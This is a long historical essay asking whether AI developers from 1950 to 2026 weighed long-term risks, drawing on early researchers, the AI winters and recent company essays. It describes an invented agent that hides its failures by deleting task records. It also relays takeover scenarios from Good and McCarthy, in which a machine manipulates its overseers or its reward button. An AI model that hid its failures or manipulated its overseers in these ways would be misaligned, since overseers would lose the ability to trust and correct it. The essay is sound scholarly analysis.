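# Do AI developers consider long-term consequences? The evidence from 1950 to 2026

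## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work that requires thought when people do it. It began as a small university field in the 1950s and has become an industry in which a handful of companies compete to train the most capable systems. For most of that time, some of the people who build AI have also warned that in the long run it might put large numbers of people out of work, make surveillance cheap, concentrate power in a few hands, or escape human control altogether. People disagree about how far AI developers as a group have weighed such outcomes, and about the harder question of whether the worry has changed what they built, tested, released or held back.

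The puzzle is clearest among the heads of AI companies, many of whom call their product dangerous but still build it quickly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed it (IT Brew, 2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). All three companies have since trained much more capable systems.

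Three and a half years later the tension remained. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry must slow down, but also that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. In September, Umoh had argued in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must at some point lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

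### Terms

Long-run consequences are effects that appear years after someone builds a system, or that nobody can undo. They include social harm as well as loss of human control. A hiring program that slowly shuts one group out of a profession has long-run consequences even if it does exactly what its owners want. Many of the most serious warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or what might come after it. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A developer can still think hard about long-run consequences without believing that AGI is near or even possible.

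A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this count includes later modifications as well as the original training run. A fixed threshold suits a statute but works less well for a history, because it would exclude even the most advanced laboratories of 1970, which also had choices to make.

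Move-fast culture is a way of running a firm that rewards early release and leaves errors to be fixed later, best known from the motto "move fast and break things". It works tolerably for faults that a firm can notice and repair, but less well where the harm takes years to show or cannot be reversed, which is why it often comes up in arguments about AI. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fell sharply. Historians usually count two, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. They matter here because researchers who fear for their next grant may find it hard to think decades ahead.

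### Knowledge, stated concern, spending and changed decisions

Arguments about whether AI developers "care" tend to stay unresolved because people mean different things by the word. It can mean that developers know of a risk, say they are concerned about it, spend money on safety, or have changed a decision because of the risk, and a company can do any of these without doing the next.

Larkfield is an invented company that sells an AI agent, a program that carries out office tasks on its own. A tester finds that the agent sometimes deletes the record of a task it has failed. She writes a memo arguing that if thousands of firms come to rely on such agents, their managers may in a few years no longer know what has happened in their own accounts. Two executives read the memo and file it, so Larkfield knows of a long-run risk but has done nothing more.

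In March the chief executive gives a speech about the danger of machines that conceal their mistakes, and he may well mean it. The budget he approves the following week contains no money for the problem, so at this point Larkfield has only knowledge and stated concern. In June he hires twelve researchers to work on it and gives them a share of the company's computers, which counts as spending. In September the researchers report that the fault persists and ask for two more months, but Larkfield launches on the planned date. Larkfield would have changed a decision if it had moved the date or kept the agent out of accounting work because of the report.

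Each step produces different evidence. The memo is usually kept in a private file. Outsiders can read the speech as soon as it is given, and they can estimate the spending from job titles and published research. To tell whether a decision changed, they would need to know what the company would otherwise have done, and they seldom do. Stated concern is therefore the easiest of the four to document, although the public has most at stake in the decisions.

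The sequence of events can also mislead. Larkfield might postpone its launch because its servers are not ready and later attribute the delay to caution. An unchanged launch date also would not prove that the twelve researchers had achieved nothing. If they had repaired the fault by September, the agent would have launched on time and been safer.

### Stated concern and revealed priority

Stated concern is what developers say or write about risk. Revealed priority is the time, money, staff or market position they give up for safety. The second term is adapted from "revealed preference" in economics, which means working out what people want from what they choose when the choice requires giving something up.

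Scholars of international politics use a related idea, the costly signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a pledge or commitment whose maker will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if they back down. CSET wrote about policymakers, but the reasoning also applies to companies. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses the same problem as "fakeability", or how easily a signal can be sent successfully without the action that goes with it. A signature under a one-sentence statement is easy to fake in this sense. It commits the signatory to no date, sum or rule, so a company that ignored the risk could sign as easily as one that worried about it.

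Warnings can also be profitable, because calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that some sceptics fear talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the largest firms over smaller competitors. Amodei published the first of his two essays on slowing down in September 2026. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, readings of it ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering to a plan that fell far short of the danger. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) grants that the concern might be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive deplored and was telling investors of a possible market of $30 trillion.

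Stated concern still has some value. A public warning gives employees, journalists and legislators something to hold against the company later, so it may become harder to ignore over time. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He says he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, though the mechanism is plausible enough.

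Claims about revealed priority are now common as well. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". Both statements are relevant because they name a sacrifice, but they are the companies' own accounts of what they gave up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's record mixed: sometimes it does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes it does not, and sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

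Revealed priority can also miss evidence, because it captures only visible sacrifices. If someone drops a product idea in a first meeting because it seems too dangerous, there is no launch date to move and probably no document recording the decision. A firm that was cautious early could therefore look, on paper, much like one that never faced a hard choice.

### Why haste is ambiguous

Even a complete record of what a company did would not show why it did it. A company may hurry for at least four reasons, only one of which is indifference to long-term consequences.

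The simplest explanation is indifference, meaning that the firm wants market share and leaves others to deal with long-run harm. But commercial pressure can produce the same conduct in a firm whose staff are privately uneasy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, himself warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Indifference is difficult to prove from documents because people rarely write down that they do not care. More often there is no record of their views at all, which could also be because an archive was lost or a lawyer was cautious.

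A firm may also hurry because it thinks the risk is small. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign the 2023 statement, and he has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. But in TVW's report he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. He disagrees with the signatories about which long-term consequence to expect, so anyone who counted only fear of extinction would wrongly class him as unconcerned. A milder version of the belief that the risk is small holds that it is large in general but small in careful hands. Amodei holds something like this view. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues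 for it.

Some developers hold that early release makes AI safer. They argue that ordinary users find faults no laboratory would think to test for, while the systems are still too weak to do great damage, and that schools, courts and employers get time to adapt. Amodei makes a related argument about building models. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, the models had become worth studying and a slowdown made more sense. But a firm with no concern for safety would also release early, so conduct after launch is better evidence of a firm's motives. A firm that releases in order to learn should watch closely for harm and be ready to withdraw a product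 when it finds some. The argument for early release is also weakest for harms that nobody can reverse.

Finally, a firm may expect its rivals to go ahead whatever it does, which can make haste look prudent. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if a careless rival leads the field and at 6 per cent if it leads the field itself. Entering the race then seems to remove four percentage points of risk. But another strong competitor also makes everybody else hurry, and if that raises the risk by more than four points, the company has made matters worse by entering. Amodei argues along these lines. He says that not building AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's example draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as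 the race for better safety practice. Nobody can measure how much risk a company removes by leading or adds by making others hurry, so a company can cite its rivals to defend almost any speed.

A developer who hurries only because of rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all, so support for such rules is a partial test of motive. Some developers do ask for one. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Support for common rules fits fear of rivals better than indifference, but it is not proof. A leading firm may also expect such rules to protect its lead, and developers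 give up little by calling for joint action until that action happens.

The motives mix within one company and probably within one person. A belief in large benefits strengthens all of them, because it makes waiting seem harmful too. Amodei, for example, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence ranges from the papers of early researchers to the launch records of present-day companies, and each kind has a typical weakness. Surviving papers over-represent famous researchers, because archives chose to keep their letters and lectures. Survey answers depend on how the questions are worded and who replies. Counts of safety papers and staff measure effort, not whether anyone acted on the results. Former employees know what happened inside, but they are a self-selected group, because they left and spoke out. Umoh adds that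 the longer someone has taken part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to absolve themselves. Companies report on themselves. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed the training of its next model, the critical blog Tech Trenches remarked in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

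## What early AI researchers wrote and discussed, 1950 to 1980

The papers, broadcasts and letters of the period show that some early AI researchers discussed the risks of their work, but they contain very little sign that anybody planned research differently as a result. The best-known criticism of the founders of AI, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), overstates their silence. Bostrom wrote that the pioneers for the most part did not countenance the possibility that their work might involve risk, and that they "gave no lip service", let alone serious thought, to safety concerns about artificial minds.

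### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, spoke about machines taking control five years before the field of AI had a name. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought intellectuals would resist them for fear of losing their jobs. He also thought the machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes his conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

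Turing offered no remedy and did not suggest that anyone should stop. In another broadcast that year, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". *Mocking AI Panic* also quotes his statement that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". On that time scale, he had no reason to change his near-term plans.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he had already predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In a lecture in December 1959, he discussed machines that learn. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief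 that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers (draughts) programs could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. Machines also work faster than people, so an engineer who could in principle understand a machine's behaviour might not do so until long after it had finished the job, when criticism would be useless.

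Wiener then added that a machine pursues the purpose its owner has given it, which the owner may have described badly. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Neither argument requires a machine with a will of its own, or even one more intelligent than a person.

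Wiener called for more imagination about where the research might lead and less confidence that faster was better, but not for an end to the research. He had gone further in 1947, when he publicly refused to give an engineer in the aircraft industry a paper of his that was useful for guided missiles. He also said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. Concern about consequences did change his decision in this case, but the decision was about weapons, and AI did not yet exist as a field.

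Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he said, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears that computers will develop a will of their own and rebel. It is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, in which the machine ruins its owner by doing what he specified.

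Samuel's own program also cast doubt on his slogan. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reviewed the field for *Nature* in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). He noted that the program had learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself, and thought this had helped to discredit cruder versions of the idea that "you only get out what you put in".

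Samuel never changed his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He also considered jobs, and thought computers would be displacing more office workers than factory workers if a growing economy did not have an insatiable demand for data processing. Samuel had thought about the consequences and decided they were mostly good, which places him with the developers who judge the risk to be small.

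### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing and Michie at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. By 1959 he was writing that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings", he wrote in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes.

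In his best-known paper, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom quotes this argument shortly before he makes his charge, so he presumably wrote "for the most part" because he counted Good as an exception.

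Good attached the condition about control almost in passing, though. As Powell (2023) points out in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, the paper acknowledges that humanity might become redundant but is mainly about research ideas that could help bring about ultraintelligence. Good opens it by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He saw the danger clearly, but he thought it was a reason to get the design right rather than to slow down.

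In 1970 Good gave safeguards more attention. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. He replied that the machine could recommend who should operate the switch, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", much as they do with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the subject, and hoped that the implications and safeguards would "have been thoroughly discussed" by 1980. No such association seems to have existed by then.

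There was some public discussion, but not much. Muehlhauser's timeline has six entries from 1951 to 1977. Three are from Turing and Good, and two of the others are based partly or wholly on novels. Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete and included only new ideas, so it leaves out people who repeated a known worry. But researchers almost certainly knew of the fear itself. In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), which opened with the ancient notion that man-made devices might overwhelm and destroy their makers.

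### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The best evidence of what researchers said among themselves comes from a conference at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Powell reconstructed it from the papers of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it, and from Michie's papers in the British Library. Michie had proposed the conference and corresponded with the foundation for almost two years to get funding.

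The group consisted of ten men. Besides Michie, it included John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". (Powell's list places McCarthy at MIT, but he had moved to Stanford ten years earlier.)

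Nobody on the panel came from the social sciences or the humanities. Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, was a psychologist and attended the conference. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of it, but William Olson, the director of the villa, grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees", and she does not appear in Green's outline of the discussion. Olson thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists".

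The subject of the meeting changed while Michie was planning it. His first title was *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, and in April 1971 he described the scope entirely in terms of threats, among them unemployment, military dangers and damage to the way people see their own intelligence. By the time the group met, the title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad. The change matters because a group can list the implications of research without discussing what the researchers themselves should do, which was the subject of the first title.

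Michie also relied heavily on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and had since left. Gregory argued that the most important questions were about the ethics of responsibility. He gave the example of a machine that acts as a judge, which he said raised a moral issue that nobody could settle by adding up outcomes. Gregory did not attend the meeting, and the group that did preferred forecasting. Michie gave them the same questionnaire on the first and last days, asking when machines would match adult intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

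Even so, the group was specific about what might go wrong. Green's outline includes:

- loss of freedom as people hand decisions to machines
- loss of control because nobody can understand complex systems
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values
- "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny" through better techniques of detecting, persuading and coercing people
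- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

The list covers loss of human control, surveillance, concentrated power and races between countries, and most of it would fit in a list written today. It is strong evidence that the pioneers at least discussed safety.

The proposed remedies were weaker. The group considered state monitoring of access to large databases, but mostly proposed further research, such as programs that could understand other programs. Green also suggested that computers might help to test new policy proposals. He listed the possibility that people would merge with computers into "mixed societies" as "controversial as to whether good or bad". The document committed nobody to any action. It ended with a joint conclusion, signed by the whole group, that "increasingly important social consequences" could now be seen to follow from computer science and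 automation, but that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree".

Michie described the meeting to readers of *Nature* the following February. He warned that city dwellers might come to depend on systems they could no longer fully understand or control, and suggested auditing procedures for computer programs. He left out the political dangers that the group had discussed in private, including megalomaniacs, tyranny and cut-throat competition. He may have lacked space, since most of the article is a technical review.

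He also told those readers that the work was an early stage of a study "expected to occupy a number of years". He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, against the advice of the banker Balfour, who had found "rather little support" for the idea among the others. He tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. As his colleagues lost interest, he invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams to the planned Spetsai meeting. By then his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour.

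### Why the group put the question off

Powell attributes the cautious conclusion to researchers' fear for their funding and their faith in the technology, including its ability to advise on its own risks. She argues that it was disingenuous to claim it was "too early" to speculate, since the participants had speculated freely for five days.

Powell's case about funding is strongest for Michie. The Lighthill report, a government-backed review critical of his work, was in preparation while he planned the meeting. Over the same months, his emphasis moved from threats to a balance of threats and benefits. The timing is suggestive, but Powell says only that the report "might have influenced" him. A British review also cannot directly explain why the Americans and the researcher from Mitsubishi were reserved.

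Faith in the technology better describes McCarthy's position, which he set out to Michie in April 1972. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that this required fundamental discoveries and might take five years or five hundred. He argued that policy could wait until researchers knew more, because they would then understand the consequences far better and could put the question to the machine itself. He doubted the conference would be worth anyone's time.

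McCarthy did identify one real danger, which was that someone might build a system that improved itself without its designers understanding how. A machine programmed to make its designer press a reward button might control him if that were easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered existing attempts of this kind too primitive to be dangerous. He favoured understanding intelligence first and programming it deliberately, which he thought was both safer and the most likely to succeed. He therefore gave up nothing by choosing this approach, and his research is little evidence of how far he would have gone for the sake of safety.

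The historian of AI Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that McCarthy refused to join the meeting because he thought it too soon for speculation. Powell corrects her, noting that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. But Powell's source for his phrase "too early to speculate" is the same page of Boden's book, so the wording is less certain than it looks. What McCarthy told Michie in April confirms his general attitude independently of both historians. It also makes "disingenuous" seem too harsh in his case, because he could not say whether a machine would arrive in five years or five hundred and might sincerely have thought it too early to write rules for it. Powell has a stronger case that he applied this caution unevenly, since he was confident that AI would improve policy but treated its dangers as too uncertain to act on.

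### Michie's survey of computer scientists

Michie's *Nature* article also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, says the respondents split roughly evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that. Most thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Among those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half chose "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

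At face value, this poll is the most damaging evidence against Bostrom, because it covered far more than a few famous people. Roughly half of those who answered thought that their own field, or one close to it, carried more than a negligible risk of machines taking over. But Michie did not say how many of the 67 answered that question. If only 30 did, "about half" would be about 15 people. The question also gave no number for "substantial" or date for "ultimate". AI Impacts adds that the article gives little detail about the method and doesn't make clear whether Michie ran the poll himself, although Powell credits him with it.

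The forecast dates may explain how researchers could acknowledge the risk and carry on as before. A scientist who expected human-level machines in 2022 or later could think a takeover quite likely and still leave the problem to somebody else. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that the respondents were not especially optimistic, despite early AI researchers' reputation for promising thinking machines within a few years. Writing 43 years after the survey, she noted that the forecasts of almost three quarters of them could still prove correct.

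### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT thought some of the problems were already present. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In a 1972 paper that Michie put on the reading list for Serbelloni, Weizenbaum criticised the habit of relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers.

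His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) went further and argued that people should not do certain kinds of research. He objected to any project that replaced a person with a computer in work that required respect, understanding and love. He also opposed applications with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to eavesdrop on conversations. He drew a conclusion about what to build directly from a judgment about long-run consequences, which the Serbelloni group had avoided doing.

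The response was hostile. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent", and Michie wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Powell has good grounds for rejecting the account, common among historians, that the field united against its one critic. Michie was still trying to organise a conference on social consequences in the year he wrote his review. In his own review, McCarthy discussed which worries about computers were warranted, and he considered both misuse and the motives that a human-level machine might have. Both men were willing to talk about harm, but they did not accept Weizenbaum's view that some lines of research should stop because of it.

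By 1977, there was enough scholarship on the ethical and social issues of AI for a survey. *Social implications of intelligent machines* (Boden, 1977) reviewed it for an audience of engineers.

### How far Bostrom was right

Bostrom's claim is inaccurate as a statement about what the pioneers said. Turing and Good wrote about machines beyond human control, McCarthy considered how a machine might manipulate its designer, and Michie spent years trying to get his colleagues to discuss the subject. Bostrom's "for the most part" is harder to refute, because the surviving evidence covers so few people. The letters and papers show what perhaps twenty researchers thought, nearly all of them prominent men at a few British and American institutions. The poll adds 67 more, but they only ticked boxes on a form. Hundreds of others left no known opinion, and nobody can tell whether they had dismissed the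 question or had never thought about it.

Examples of researchers changing their plans are much harder to find. Wiener's 1947 refusal came too early to count as a decision about AI, and Weizenbaum mostly told other people what they should not build. Powell's descriptions of the Serbelloni papers and Michie's later correspondence include no project that anyone dropped, delayed or redesigned because of a long-run risk. These men wrote to one another about such risks, so one would expect them to have mentioned a decision like that, though it might have gone unrecorded.

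Still, waiting may have been sensible. In 1973 Michie described a robot at Stanford that assembled a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, and programs at Edinburgh that stacked rings on pegs. He also described a toy problem in which a robot had to move a red object between two places called "here" and "there". Even that was intractable for a computer when stated in formal logic. Nobody could have tested a safeguard for an ultraintelligent machine on systems like these. The field later turned from hand-written symbolic rules to neural networks, which learn from data, so detailed safety rules from 1972 might have been useless.

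This defence does not cover everything on the group's list. Governments could misuse large databases without intelligent machines, and Michie expected the computer networks that would run cities to "develop anyway" from conventional technology. An association of the kind Good proposed, a second conference or an undergraduate course would not have delayed any research, but Michie could find hardly any colleagues willing to help with the last two.

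## Funding collapses and the turn to short-term, narrow work

Michie's colleagues lost interest in social consequences in the same years that governments lost patience with AI. People who were there give good evidence that the AI winters led researchers to promise small, near-term results and to stop talking about machines as intelligent as people. The claim that this change also led them to stop thinking about what such machines might do rests mostly on inference, and several facts count against it.

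A funding collapse can turn AI researchers toward short-term work without anyone deciding that the long run doesn't matter. Researchers promise more than they can deliver, and disappointed funders begin to ask for applications. Grants, jobs and publications then come to depend on narrow results. Eventually human-level AI becomes an embarrassing subject, which researchers avoid even when no funders are present.

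### From promises to applications

Some early promises were very large. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, but finds that later writers commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

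Machine translation was the first branch of the field to lose its funding. In 1966 ALPAC, a US advisory committee, found that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that none was about to. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. ALPAC had still favored long-term research. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped with practical translation, but the funders largely ignored this advice.

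Congress put similar pressure on military research with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function. This mattered a great deal to AI because the department's research agency, now called DARPA, was the field's main sponsor in the United States.

One casualty was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Nils Nilsson, who helped to build it, writes in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that Shakey was the first robot that could plan, reason and learn as well as see its surroundings and check its own progress. In one experiment, it had to push a box off a platform, so it planned to push a ramp up to the platform and then drive up the ramp. The SRI team had grand plans for further work, but DARPA declined to continue, and the project ended in 1972. Nilsson blames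 the agency's turn to applications in the early 1970s.

The researchers then persuaded DARPA to fund a "computer-based consultant" with obvious military relevance. Nilsson says it was "pretty much a continuation" of the work on Shakey, except that a person carried out the planned tasks instead of a robot. The researchers were still interested in general methods, but they now had to justify that interest by a specific use. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would sometimes ask exactly what the robot would do, and they were seldom satisfied with the answer that it was supposed to be general-purpose.

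In Britain the pressure came from a single report. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his findings in 1973. Lighthill divided the field into three parts and saw value in the two specialised ones, which were advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the third, which was supposed to connect the other two. It included general-purpose robots and most resembled a search for general intelligence. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

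### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Money returned in the early 1980s, mainly for expert systems, programs that store a human specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called R1 to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The goal was already narrow, since investors wanted programs that did one job well.

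Some researchers expected the boom to end badly. In August 1984, near its height, the field's American association, AAAI, held a panel on whether AI could avoid or survive a new dark age. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case in which the big military and Japanese projects failed within five years, every start-up collapsed, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Researchers would then hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought this outcome unlikely, but wanted the field to prevent it by disciplining itself and educating the public.

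Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the damage had already begun, and he blamed success. A representative of the military research agency had told him that it had more money for scientific research than there were scientists to spend it on. The agency could not raise university salaries, and companies were offering "tremendous amounts" to people who would develop products, an attraction Schank understood because he had started companies himself. He had also heard a rumour, which he identified as one, that the conference was accepting only completed work that year. He thought this was a "horrible" idea because it excluded work that was still unformed. He said that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems, and that newcomers might come to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system.

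An audience member from one of the largest US companies said his firm had a group of four people working on AI and wanted to keep expectations low. Although money was still plentiful, the firm was already moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". Schank, a leading researcher, encouraged the change, saying he would be more comfortable if the company described them as smart programmers working on hard problems.

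The collapse came in the second half of the decade. Expert systems were expensive to build and maintain, and they failed badly outside the subjects their rules covered. John McCarthy is said to have told MYCIN, a medical program, about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, and the program accepted the entry. General-purpose workstations also overtook the costly special computers on which many expert systems ran. Nilsson, citing the historian Alex Roland, reports that DARPA's budget for basic AI and related research fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. Carnegie Mellon University received more money for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles during the same period, so DARPA was protecting some projects with a clear use while it reduced the total.

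The commercial decline was gradual. Of the four best-known expert-system companies that Senator follows, two were acquired in 1998 and 1999, one closed between 2007 and 2010, and the last sold its assets in 2019. Researchers felt the change sooner. Senator writes that research money in the second AI winter tended to go to specific applications, such as image understanding, rather than to general approaches. He also writes that during a winter, proposals replace the term "AI" with substitutes such as "decision support", much as McDermott had predicted.

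### Respectability

Even before the boom, AI researchers knew that outsiders might not take them seriously. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers in that position had good reason to avoid grand claims, whatever they believed in private.

Nilsson's (1995) *Eye on the Prize* is the most useful account of the effect on research. It describes a major shift from programs meant to have people's general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs", whose competence was "highly specialized and limited to particular areas of expertise". Nilsson expected future general programs to use performance programs as tools, much as people do, so he did not think the specialised work was wasted. He also claimed that a return to general, humanlike AI was already beginning.

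Nilsson was more critical of his colleagues' motives. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, he complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". By his account, they said that AI used to be criticised for its flossiness, and that the field should not risk its reputation now that it had made solid progress. He thought this led to more work on "weak AI", which aids human thought, and less on "strong AI", which attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence.

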